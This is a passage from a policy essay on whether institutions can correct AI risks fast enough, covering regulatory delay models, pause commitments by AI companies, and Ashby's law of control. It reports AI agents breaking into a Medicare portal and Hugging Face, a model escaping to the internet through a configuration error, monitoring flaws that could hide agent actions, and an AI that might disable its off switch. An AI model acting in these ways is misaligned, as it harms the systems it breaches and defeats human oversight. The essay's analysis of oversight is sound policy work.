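The left side is greater than 1 for any angle ωτ between 0 and a right angle, so the equation has a solution in that range only if aτ is less than 1. As aτ approaches 1, the angle shrinks to zero and the upper limit on k, a / cos(ωτ), falls to the lower limit, so no strength of correction works once aτ reaches 1.

Since a equals ln 2 divided by the doubling time, the delay has to be shorter than about 1.44 doubling times. That is 5.8 months at a four-month doubling and 10.1 months at seven. The regulator gets into difficulty well before she reaches the limit, as these values for a four-month doubling show:

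| Delay | Correction strengths that work |
|---|---|
| 1 month | between 1 and 8.4 times a |
| 3 months | between 1 and 2.4 times a |
| 5 months | between 1 and 1.2 times a |
| 6 months | none |

She can be badly wrong about how hard to push and still succeed if the delay is one month, but she has to get it almost exactly right if the delay is five months.

The model leaves out a lot. Real deviations eventually reach a limit, and excessive strictness does not usually compound the way x does below zero. Nobody knows how quickly any particular harm from AI would grow, so the four-month figure is borrowed from elsewhere. But whatever the exact rate, if a problem feeds on itself, a regulator who reacts only to old information can be too slow, however forcefully she acts.

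A correct forecast would remove this limit. If she can work out, when she orders a correction, how large the deviation will be when the correction takes effect, then the correction is k · x(t), the delay drops out of the equation, and any k above a works again. To make this forecast, she has to multiply the old figure by the expected growth and subtract the effect of corrections that she has already ordered but that haven't yet taken effect. Without the subtraction, the forecast just amounts to a larger k.

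The forecast also has to be accurate. Any error in her starting figure grows along with the deviation, so if the deviation doubles every four months, the error is 23 times as large after 18 months. If she plans for a doubling time of seven months and the actual time is four, she prepares for sixfold growth and gets 23-fold. A problem that first appears after she has made the forecast goes uncorrected for the full delay. Dickinson objects to early rules for much the same reason: regulators have to "guess at the pace and path of innovation".

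### Where the time goes

One recent case is documented well enough to divide the delay into stages. In June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI agent, working on a request to research medical spending, hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. The dates below come from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

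| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 88 |
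| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute find out | 92 |

Nearly all of the government's delay was in detection. For the first 84 of the 88 days before the portal went offline, nobody at the agency knew there was a problem. Staff then took four days, including a weekend, to check the report, and they switched off the portal the day they agreed to.

OpenAI had known about the breach for about a month before it sent the email. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes his conclusion that it is "better to inform, even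 with partial information".

The agency rated the incident as low impact and found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, so the delay probably did little harm this time. But detection depended on the company's willingness to search its own records and report what it found, which is worrying.

Detection can get much faster. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, which allowed it to warn the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. If that is typical, the delay has fallen from 83 days to two. Searching for older incidents takes more work. OpenAI said it was spending over half a million US dollars a day to have AI models search some 50 petabytes of data.

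A legal deadline for reporting would have shortened only part of the delay. The Illinois bill gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The period begins when the developer has enough facts to believe an incident has occurred. Such a rule could have cut the 29 days between OpenAI's record and its email to three, but not the 54 days before that. The Medicare breach would probably not have counted anyway, because the bill covers only incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk. Australia is also considering mandatory reporting, and its government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

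The European Union, by contrast, had made its decision but could not put it into practice on time. The AI Act became law in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start on 2 August 2026, with another year for AI inside products that already had their own safety rules. But the technical standards that would help companies comply were late, so the EU moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original deadlines.

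The postponement was defensible, because companies would otherwise have faced duties without an agreed way to meet them. But it added 16 months to the first deadline, enough time for a 16-fold increase if the doubling time is four months, or about a fivefold increase if it is seven. Even when legislators pass an act on time, they can still have to wait for the slowest body it relies on.

### Designing faster corrections

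One remedy is planned adaptive regulation, in which lawmakers decide at the outset when regulators will review a rule and what evidence they will collect for the review. The Illinois bill contains a mild version. Starting in 2029, a state agency must report every year on safety incidents and recommend any updates to the act. The legislature would still have to pass each update, so the report would mainly help the state detect problems sooner.

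Scheduled reviews can also happen late or change nothing. The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air-quality standards every five years, yet the lead standard it set in 1978 stayed the same until 2008. Even a punctual five-year review would be far too slow for something that doubled every four months, which would grow about 33,000-fold between reviews.

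A sunset clause puts more pressure on legislators because the law expires on a fixed date unless they renew it. When the US Congress passed the Patriot Act in 2001, it set sixteen surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. It made fourteen of them permanent in 2006 and extended the other two several times, until they lapsed in 2020. The deadline forced Congress to vote, but Congress didn't change much. Sunset clauses are also risky for safety rules, because a gridlocked legislature may let a rule expire while people still need it, whereas an ordinary law would stay in force even if it were outdated.

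The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a more powerful mechanism, called an "adjustment", for tightening limits on chemicals it already covers. If members cannot agree unanimously, they can adopt an adjustment by a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. The new limit then binds every member without ratification, whereas treaties normally change by amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

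The members used this procedure early. In 1987 they agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 they decided to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for developed countries forward to 1996. They still need an amendment to cover a new group of chemicals. They adopted the one on hydrofluorocarbons in October 2016, but it did not enter into force until January 2019.

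Even the fast procedure takes about a year. Members must receive a proposal six months before the meeting, and an adjustment takes effect six months after they receive formal notice. That was quick enough for the ozone layer, which changes over decades. In the toy model, a year is too long whether the doubling time is four months or seven. The procedure also works only because the members agreed in advance on what they could adjust. A treaty on AI would need a similar list of adjustable terms, such as a computing threshold.

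Stock exchanges correct mistakes much faster. After the crash of October 1987, US regulators introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices fall too far. Under rules in force since 2013, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent, although neither halt applies near the end of the day. At 20 per cent, trading ends for the day. Exchanges can detect a fall and halt trading within moments because regulators decided years ago how to respond.

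Market-wide trading halts have a mixed record. In March 2020 the 7 per cent halt took effect on four days. Each time, trading resumed in an orderly way and the index's fall did not reach 13 per cent. It is hard to know how much the pauses helped, because on two of those days the index closed well below the level at which trading had stopped. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell about 9 per cent and recovered most of the loss within minutes. There was no halt because the lowest threshold was then 10 per cent.

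China's experience was worse. On 4 January 2016 it introduced circuit breakers that paused trading for 15 minutes if the market moved 5 per cent and stopped it for the day at 7 per cent. The market hit both thresholds that day and again on 7 January, when trading ended in less than half an hour. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell after the first halt because they feared the second. The regulator suspended the system that evening, on its fourth day in use.

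AI lacks most of the conditions that make circuit breakers practical in stock markets. A share index is a single public number, an exchange controls the trading, and a 15-minute pause does little damage. No comparable index shows when AI development has become dangerous, and AI systems run in many companies and countries. Triggers and pauses agreed in advance also work only if people respect them once stopping becomes expensive.

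### Slowing the technology instead

In the toy model, the outcome depends on the growth rate multiplied by the delay, so halving the rate helps as much as halving the delay. In Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), the researcher Lukas Finnveden tentatively suggests that technological and economic growth worldwide should be "no more than 5x faster than 2023 levels".

This would still be very fast. The world economy grows by about 3 per cent a year, so the cap would allow about 15 per cent, enough to double output every five years. A century of technological progress at the 2023 pace would take twenty years. Finnveden worries about a speed-up closer to 30-fold, in which output doubles in a single year and people have to deal with a century of new technologies in just over three years.

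In the toy model, under the cap, institutions could take up to about seven years to correct a deviation that grew only as fast as the economy. If output doubled every year instead, they would have about 17 months, slightly less than the wait for the Illinois audits. By this measure, the cap would give ordinary legislatures a reasonable chance of correcting mistakes in time.

But dangerous technologies can grow much faster than the economy as a whole. AI capabilities can advance quickly while total output barely changes, so a cap on total growth could fail to slow them. A cap would also be difficult to apply because output figures arrive months late, there is no agreed measure of technological progress, and a limit that held back weapons would hold back medicines too.

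Finnveden stresses that nations would need a way to verify that they were all slowing down, which he calls a big open problem. He suggests research on chips that cannot train AI models, so that governments could restrict chips that can with less harm to ordinary computing. He also suggests research on monitoring intense enough for rivals such as the United States and China to be confident that neither was doing secret AI research.

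Chan and colleagues discuss, among other measures, a limit on how quickly particular AI capabilities may rise. This fits the model better than a cap on the whole economy's growth, because it would slow growth where the danger is and leave most other technology alone. But regulators would need a reliable way to measure those capabilities, and METR's researchers are already finding that harder as AI improves.

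## Will rules and promises made in advance hold when they are needed?

Many proposals for handling an intelligence explosion would work like a stock exchange's circuit breaker. Governments or companies would promise now what they will do later if a certain condition, the trigger, is met. They also have to settle who measures the trigger, who declares that it has been met, what must then happen, who can waive the obligation, and how the obligation ends.

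They often leave most of this out. In its charter of 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project was "value-aligned, safety-conscious" and came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. By AGI the company means highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Here is how the promise compares with a stock-market circuit breaker:

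| Part | Circuit breaker | OpenAI's charter |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close | A careful rival comes close to AGI, which might mean a better-than-even chance of success within two years |
| Who measures | Computers, using public prices | Unspecified |
| Who declares | Nobody, because the halt is automatic | Unspecified |
| What happens | Trading stops | OpenAI stops competing and helps the rival |
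| Who can waive it | Regulators, by changing the rules | Unspecified |
| How it ends | After 15 minutes | Unspecified |

OpenAI left the specifics of its promise to "case-by-case agreements", which makes even a sincere promise easy to avoid. The company would have to judge its rival's values, estimate the rival's odds of success and then give up its own business, and nobody outside the company could insist that it was time to act.

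### A one-month pause

William MacAskill gives a more detailed proposal in a note that Forethought published in January 2026, though he describes it as unfinished work that he does not plan to pursue for now. He wants the US government to commit in advance to pausing frontier AI development for one month when the intelligence explosion begins. A panel of leading experts would decide when it has begun, guided by AI benchmarks, investment figures and macroeconomic indicators.

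During the month, the United States would host a convention to draft treaties on matters with little or no regulation. These include further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital beings, and how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and refrained from aggressive acts such as stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. MacAskill expects the United States would still have the final say, much as it wrote most of the United Nations charter.

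If the panel acted too early, politicians would not yet take the danger seriously and AI could not help the delegates much. If it acted too late, one country might be so far ahead that the others could no longer put pressure on it, for example by refusing to supply essential equipment. MacAskill thinks naming a moment is useful in itself, because a gradual acceleration gives politicians and campaigners nothing to rally around. Think tanks would also have a reason to prepare drafts.

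He chose one month because a country with a longer lead could lose that much time and still be ahead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. One month would use up about a sixth of that lead.

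That is very little time for diplomacy, though. The San Francisco conference of 1945 took two months to finish the UN charter, and it started from a draft written the year before. Negotiating the Law of the Sea convention took nine years. AI could speed up the drafting, but delegates would still have to consult their governments and strike bargains. MacAskill says his convention could be extended, but he doesn't specify who would decide, and the leader would lose more with each extra month.

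A harder problem is why the United States would keep its promise. MacAskill argues that a pause would make theft, supply cuts and pre-emptive attacks by other countries less likely, that political leaders could lose their own positions in an intelligence explosion, and that they don't act only from narrow national interest. He also suggests that machine-learning researchers could form a union and refuse to work past the threshold unless the government complied. A strike is the plan's only penalty for American non-compliance, and it would have less effect just when it was needed, because AI systems would be taking over the researchers' work.

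The treaties might not hold either if the United States gained all the power soon afterwards. MacAskill answers that the United States might follow them anyway, or that the delegates could build in guarantees, such as an agreement to develop AI jointly from then on. Only the second answer gives other countries much to rely on.

He concedes that the plan suits an explosion lasting months or a few years, which he considers the most likely kind. In a faster one, the delegates might arrive too late unless the pause began automatically. One reader of the note objected that the explosion might never come, or that the panel might mistakenly declare it because of a benchmark score. When the panel should declare depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed start. If missing the start would be fifty times as bad as pausing needlessly for a month, the panel should declare once it thinks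 there is more than a 1 in 51 chance, or about 2 per cent, that the explosion has begun. But nearly all alarms raised at that level would be false, and governments would soon stop listening.

### Norms against going first

In the Forethought article that contains the growth cap, Finnveden suggests a norm against a "first strike" intelligence explosion. Under this norm, starting one unilaterally would be a grave violation for a country or company, because it could leave every other nation powerless. A nation could start one only if somebody else already had, or if a majority of other nations agreed.

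The first exception is the dangerous one because each side would have to know what was happening inside its rival's laboratories, and a mistaken belief that the rival had started would seem to justify starting too. It's also unclear what counts as starting. If METR is right that AI has roughly doubled the pace of some work at Anthropic, governments could disagree about whether that is an intelligence explosion or just good software.

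Finnveden also proposes calling a constitutional convention once AI reaches an agreed level of ability. The first round might last a year, with 1,000 participants drawn from nations in proportion to population. They might use approval voting, in which people vote for every option they find acceptable. By present populations, about 350 participants would come from India and China and about 40 from the United States. That would be far more representative than MacAskill's convention, but the country most likely to be ahead in AI would have the least reason to accept the result. And if AI abilities doubled every four months, they would grow eightfold before the first round ended.

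Finnveden has a more modest idea for the meantime, "dubiously enforceable promises". The US Congress, for example, could pass a law promising not to use powerful AI to violate other countries' sovereignty, whether by force or by superhuman persuasion. No court could make a future government obey it, but Finnveden thinks it would make good behaviour somewhat more likely. That seems plausible, since officials who wanted to keep the promise could point to the law.

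### Triggers that inspectors can count

Scher and colleagues avoid expert judgment by basing their trigger on computation. They propose an agreement led by the United States and China with two thresholds, measured in the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The agreement would ban training above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave training below 10^22 unrestricted.

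Inspectors could check this because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a few suppliers. Governments would locate existing chips, track new ones, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored sites.

Computation is easier to measure than an AI system's abilities, but better algorithms would gradually let more dangerous systems stay below a fixed limit, as with the licensing board's threshold. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies could reveal violations. Detecting banned research is much harder than counting chips, since a new algorithm can be sent in an email.

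They are more specific than MacAskill about the conditions for ending the halt. These could include several years of success in alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. The halt might last decades, and they admit that governments do not yet have the political will for it.

### Bargains that depend on not knowing who will win

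All these plans assume that people will negotiate better once they know more. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes an important exception. You can insure a house against lightning only before lightning strikes it. Similarly, two great powers might agree to share the future while either could win, but once one has won, it will have no reason to share.

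In the paper's main example, the United States and China each have an even chance of winning a decisive advantage. The winner gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser gets 1. Both value resources by order of magnitude, so r units are worth log₁₀(r). Winning is therefore worth 4 and losing is worth 0. The gamble is worth 2 on average, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. Each side would prefer any guaranteed share above 100 units to the gamble, and an equal split would give each about 5,000.

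The surplus is whatever remains after both sides receive the least they would accept. If p is the chance of an American victory, it is

10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1−p))

| Chance that the US wins | Least the US accepts | Least China accepts | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Waiting for news reduces the expected surplus. Suppose the odds are even today, and next year's news will move the American chance to either 90 or 10 per cent. The surplus will then be 6,016 either way, which is 3,784 less than it is today. The paper proves that the expected surplus shrinks from any starting point, as long as both sides agree on the odds and update them rationally.

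The case for a deal depends mostly on two of the assumptions. The first is that neither side values resources in simple proportion to their amount. If they did, an even gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units to each, and neither would gain from a deal. A leader who believes that ruling everything is twice as good as ruling half therefore has no use for this insurance. The second assumption is that the two sides agree on the odds. If each put its own chance of winning at 95 per cent, each would demand about 6,310 units and no deal would be possible. If each put it at 80 per cent, each would accept about 1,585 units and a deal would still be possible.

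Even if the two powers signed, the stronger could break the agreement later. A reader of the article's shorter version, Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, raised this objection and pointed out that history is full of such betrayals. The outlook is a little better if the value a power places on resources is logarithmic. Holding 5,000 units is then worth 3.7. If the power tries to seize everything, and failure would leave it with 1 unit, the attempt is worth 4 times its chance of success. It gains from cheating only if that chance exceeds 92.5 per cent, so enforcement would only have to keep the risk of ruin above about 8 per cent.

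The paper suggests several ways to do that. The two powers could grow in step and watch each other closely, so that neither could gain a decisive lead in one move. They could give AI systems the authority to retaliate, or jointly build an AI-controlled force to police the agreement. They could also limit the agreement to, say, twenty years and then renegotiate, but the stronger party would then get better terms, so both might race to be stronger. Forethought is "more hopeful than not" about enforcement, although it acknowledges that leaders may find such untested mechanisms too strange to trust. *Law Following AI 3* adds contract terms that would instruct the parties' own AI agents to treat themselves as bound and to resolve any ambiguity in favour of more restraint, though somebody would still have to verify those instructions.

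Individuals could make similar bargains. Someone who feared being left poor could give up part of a possible fortune from space resources in exchange for a guaranteed minimum. But people might sign away enormous wealth before they understood it. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost at once for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich.

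Forethought therefore proposes safeguards:

- People would have to show that they understood a deal before making it.
- Courts or AI judges could cancel deals that were clearly unwise given what people knew at the time.
- Nobody could stake more than a fixed share of their future resources, perhaps 10 per cent.
- Rules could limit what the winners do with their gains, for instance by forbidding weapons.

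The cap looks the most dependable, because it limits the damage without requiring anyone to judge another person's wisdom. It would also reduce the danger of a permanent agreement that people later regret.

### When the stakes change

Cooperation usually lasts because the parties expect to need each other again. Rapid technological change weakens that expectation. Suppose that two countries each gain b a year from keeping an agreement, that cheating would end it for good, and that each values a gain next year at a fraction δ of the same gain now. The future of the agreement is then worth

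b · δ / (1 − δ)

If b is 10 and δ is 0.9, the value of the future is 90, and neither country will cheat for a one-off gain of less than 90. If there is also a 50 per cent chance every year that some new technology will make the agreement worthless, the effective δ falls to 0.45 and the value of the future to about 8, so a country that would have turned down a gain of 80 will now cheat for a gain of 9. This happens even if no new technology appears, as long as both sides expect one.

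New technology can also increase what a side gains by cheating, or change the situation so much that neither side knows what it would gain. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear missiles so that the United States and the Soviet Union would both remain vulnerable. Forethought cites it as a model for keeping rivals in balance, and it lasted thirty years. But the United States withdrew in 2002, when the Soviet Union no longer existed and the US government worried more about missiles from smaller states. The treaty allowed either side to leave on six months' notice, so the withdrawal broke no rule.

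Negotiators can partly protect an agreement by settling who will decide future questions instead of answering them all now. They can use broad standards, name an arbitrator or schedule a renegotiation. MacAskill's convention is the extreme case, since it fixes the meeting and leaves the terms open. But the stronger party can exploit any flexibility, and after an intelligence explosion one party may be far stronger.

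### Anthropic's promise to pause

The promises of AI companies are the closest thing to a test of whether commitments made in advance will hold. The test is weak because there are only a few cases, most are from 2026, and much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each would require. If its models advanced faster than its safeguards, the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026.

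Anthropic's main reason for changing the policy was competition. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that the company also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Any company that judges whether it has crossed its own threshold, and bears the consequences if it has, faces this temptation.

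The old promise was always weaker than it sounded. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless rival. The second let it do so if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely, and they would rather a company be honest about its constraints than maintain a promise it won't follow. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its word. These views are compatible, because the escape clause was in a footnote and Anthropic let people believe it had promised more than it had.

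Anthropic now promises to delay development in only two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good. In a close race against even one careless competitor, when a pause would set Anthropic back most and is perhaps most needed, it promises only to "strongly consider" pausing.

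The trigger has also been hard to define. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced that threshold with a higher one, which Anthropic revised in April and July. The company had presumably been working on the rewrite for some time, so the timing doesn't prove that it changed the threshold to avoid crossing it. But it could change the threshold whenever it wanted. The chief executive and a safety officer propose changes, the board approves them after consulting a trust that Anthropic set up to oversee its mission, and the company doesn't have to publish them before the day they take effect.

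One way to cross the present threshold is for overall AI capabilities to advance twice as fast as before, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, and in a way that suggests even greater acceleration to come. METR's November estimate of a rough doubling at Anthropic almost exactly matches the required rate, though it covers a narrower set of tasks. Anthropic decides whether the threshold has been crossed, and even if it declares that it has, a delay would follow in only one of the two situations above.

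Anthropic weakened some of its commitments, but it kept its existing safeguards and promised regular reports on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. In April it gave the trust the power to ask for outside reviews of those reports and to approve the reviewers.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has paused training more than once. In July 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then suspended some training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

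In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI set teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. It announced this on 23 October, a day after METR and the safety group Redwood Research disclosed flaws they had found in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these flaws to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

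The company also held back products. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was the first model it rated "Critical" for cyber security under its safety framework, and it gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company then dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

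These decisions show that a leading company can stop during a race, which many people had doubted. They are weaker evidence that a company will keep promises made in advance. Only the limits on Astra's hacking abilities followed from a threshold set in advance. The two training pauses came after something had already gone wrong, and OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to resume. The pauses were also short, and nobody knows whether OpenAI would have accepted a six-month pause that let a rival overtake it.

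### A board that could dismiss the chief executive

OpenAI had tried to make its promises more durable by putting the company under the control of a nonprofit board that owed its duty to humanity instead of to investors. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

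OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it could not enforce its decision. The episode showed who could overrule the board, and any future attempt to halt a profitable project would face the same people. It did not test a safety rule, because the board never said that it had dismissed Altman over a particular danger.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure that would have ended the nonprofit's control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, and completed a different restructuring that October. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, and a stake of about 26 per cent.

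The restructuring also removed OpenAI's promise to cap its investors' returns, which few people had expected to matter soon. The cap was 100 times their money for the earliest investors, and anything above it was to go to the nonprofit. The cap was meant for a future in which AI produced enormous wealth. OpenAI abolished it once such wealth began to look possible and the company needed more capital, although the nonprofit received a right to additional shares if the company's value rose more than tenfold over fifteen years. OpenAI had given up little by making the promise when the company was worth little. The two attorneys general were a more effective check, probably because they could block the deal and had no stake in the company.

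### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the accord is one page long. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

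Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains that it has no legal force, no penalties and no federal agency in charge of compliance. The accord also doesn't specify any finding that would require a company to act. Even if an auditor reported that a model was out of control, no company would have promised to stop using it.

Since then the signatories have at least agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would set up the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have the board committees meet by the January deadline. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, so these steps will be a fair test of whether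 the companies keep easy promises. Legal force would matter more, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the government was considering it for the accord.

### Triggers that nobody can read

A promise with penalties and an independent judge would still fail if nobody could tell whether the trigger had occurred. METR's time horizon is an obvious candidate for a trigger because it puts AI ability on a single scale. But *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks METR had in May 2026, and the best models had already reached that range. A treaty that required a pause at 40 hours could not have been enforced, because nobody could have reliably measured whether a model had reached that threshold.

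Long tasks are expensive to write and to test on people, so there are few of them, and success rates measured on so few tasks are imprecise. If a model completes five out of ten very long tasks, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 19 to 81 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. From the same results, a company that wanted to avoid a pause could defend the lower figure and a rival that wanted to impose one could defend the higher.

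Governments could base the trigger on something easier to observe, such as computation or spending, and accept that it will become a worse measure of what they care about. They could also use incidents as triggers. Nobody disputed that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, but a trigger like that takes effect only after the harm has begun. That may be good enough for dangers that people can survive once.

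Another option is to require the developer to show that a model is not dangerous, instead of requiring proof that it is, so that the rule still takes effect when the measurement fails. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. Those safeguards took a lot of work, but Anthropic could keep competing with them in place. If the rule requires a halt instead, it could stop development until someone knows how to prove that a model is safe. Scher and colleagues accept that consequence, but Anthropic has decided that it can't accept it alone.

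## Can people govern systems more capable than themselves?

Evidence that a model is safe helps a government only if someone there can judge that evidence. That person may know far less than the developer, and in time both may know less than the model. The capability gap is the difference in ability between a system and those who oversee it. People already cope with such gaps. Legislators supervise central bankers, though few could set an interest rate themselves, and patients choose between surgeons without being able to operate. But a surgeon is more capable than her patients in one subject, and other surgeons can check her work, whereas a superintelligence would be more capable than everyone in almost every subject.

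### How many responses does a regulator need?

The best-known limit on control comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, explains it with a game. One player represents disturbances and picks a row of a table. The other, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column. The cell where the row and column meet is the outcome.

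| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

A regulator who wants outcome a can always get it by answering row 1 with β, row 2 with α and row 3 with γ. If she had only α and β, she would fail whenever the other player chose row 3.

Ashby's law of requisite variety generalises this. It applies when no response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances, so that no column contains a repeat. The number of different outcomes then cannot be smaller than the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Variety is usually measured in bits, and a choice among n equally likely possibilities has log₂ n of them. Division then becomes subtraction:

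V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

Suppose a regulator faces 64 equally likely disturbances (6 bits) and has 8 responses (3 bits). At least 3 bits of variety remain, which means at least 8 different outcomes, because each response can produce a given outcome for only one disturbance. If only one outcome is acceptable, the regulator can produce it for at most 8 disturbances, and at least 56 will end badly.

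This is the best case. A regulator who responds inconsistently does worse, as Ashby's more general version shows:

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R)

H is uncertainty in bits, E is the outcome, D is the disturbance and R is the response. H(R|D) measures how unpredictable the response remains to someone who knows the disturbance. If one of the regulator's three bits is arbitrary, perhaps because two inspectors would treat the same case differently, the minimum uncertainty about the outcome rises from 3 bits to 4, or 16 equally likely outcomes. Unused powers don't lower this minimum either. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* distinguishes what a controller can do from what it will do, and only the second matters for Ashby's law. In the example, an agency that has eight legal powers but only ever uses three leaves at least 22 outcomes.

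Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* points out that a controller does not always need as many responses as there are disturbances. A bacterium has only two actions, moving at random more quickly or more slowly, and these are normally enough for it to find food and avoid poisons. People often quote the law in a stronger form, which requires at least as many responses as disturbances. If that form held in general, it would be hopeless for people to govern a superintelligence.

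The exception is when one response works against many disturbances. In an exercise of Ashby's, a butler expects one of three guests. Two of them drink sherry and the third drinks gin, so he needs only two bottles to be ready for any of them. If each response can give the same outcome for up to k disturbances, the minimum number of outcomes is divided by k. With 64 disturbances, 8 responses and a k of 8, a single outcome is possible.

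An off switch is the extreme case because one response covers all 64 disturbances. Whatever an AI system is doing wrong, switching it off stops it. Ashby's law therefore doesn't show that the less capable can never control the more capable. But stopping the system has to be acceptable, and it won't be if hospitals and power grids depend on it. The table also has to stay fixed. Ashby treats it as part of the "hard external world" that a regulator takes for granted, but a sufficiently capable AI system might change it by disabling the switch or persuading people not to use it. A capability gap is dangerous more because the system could alter the table than because it could produce many disturbances.

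### What the regulator gets to see

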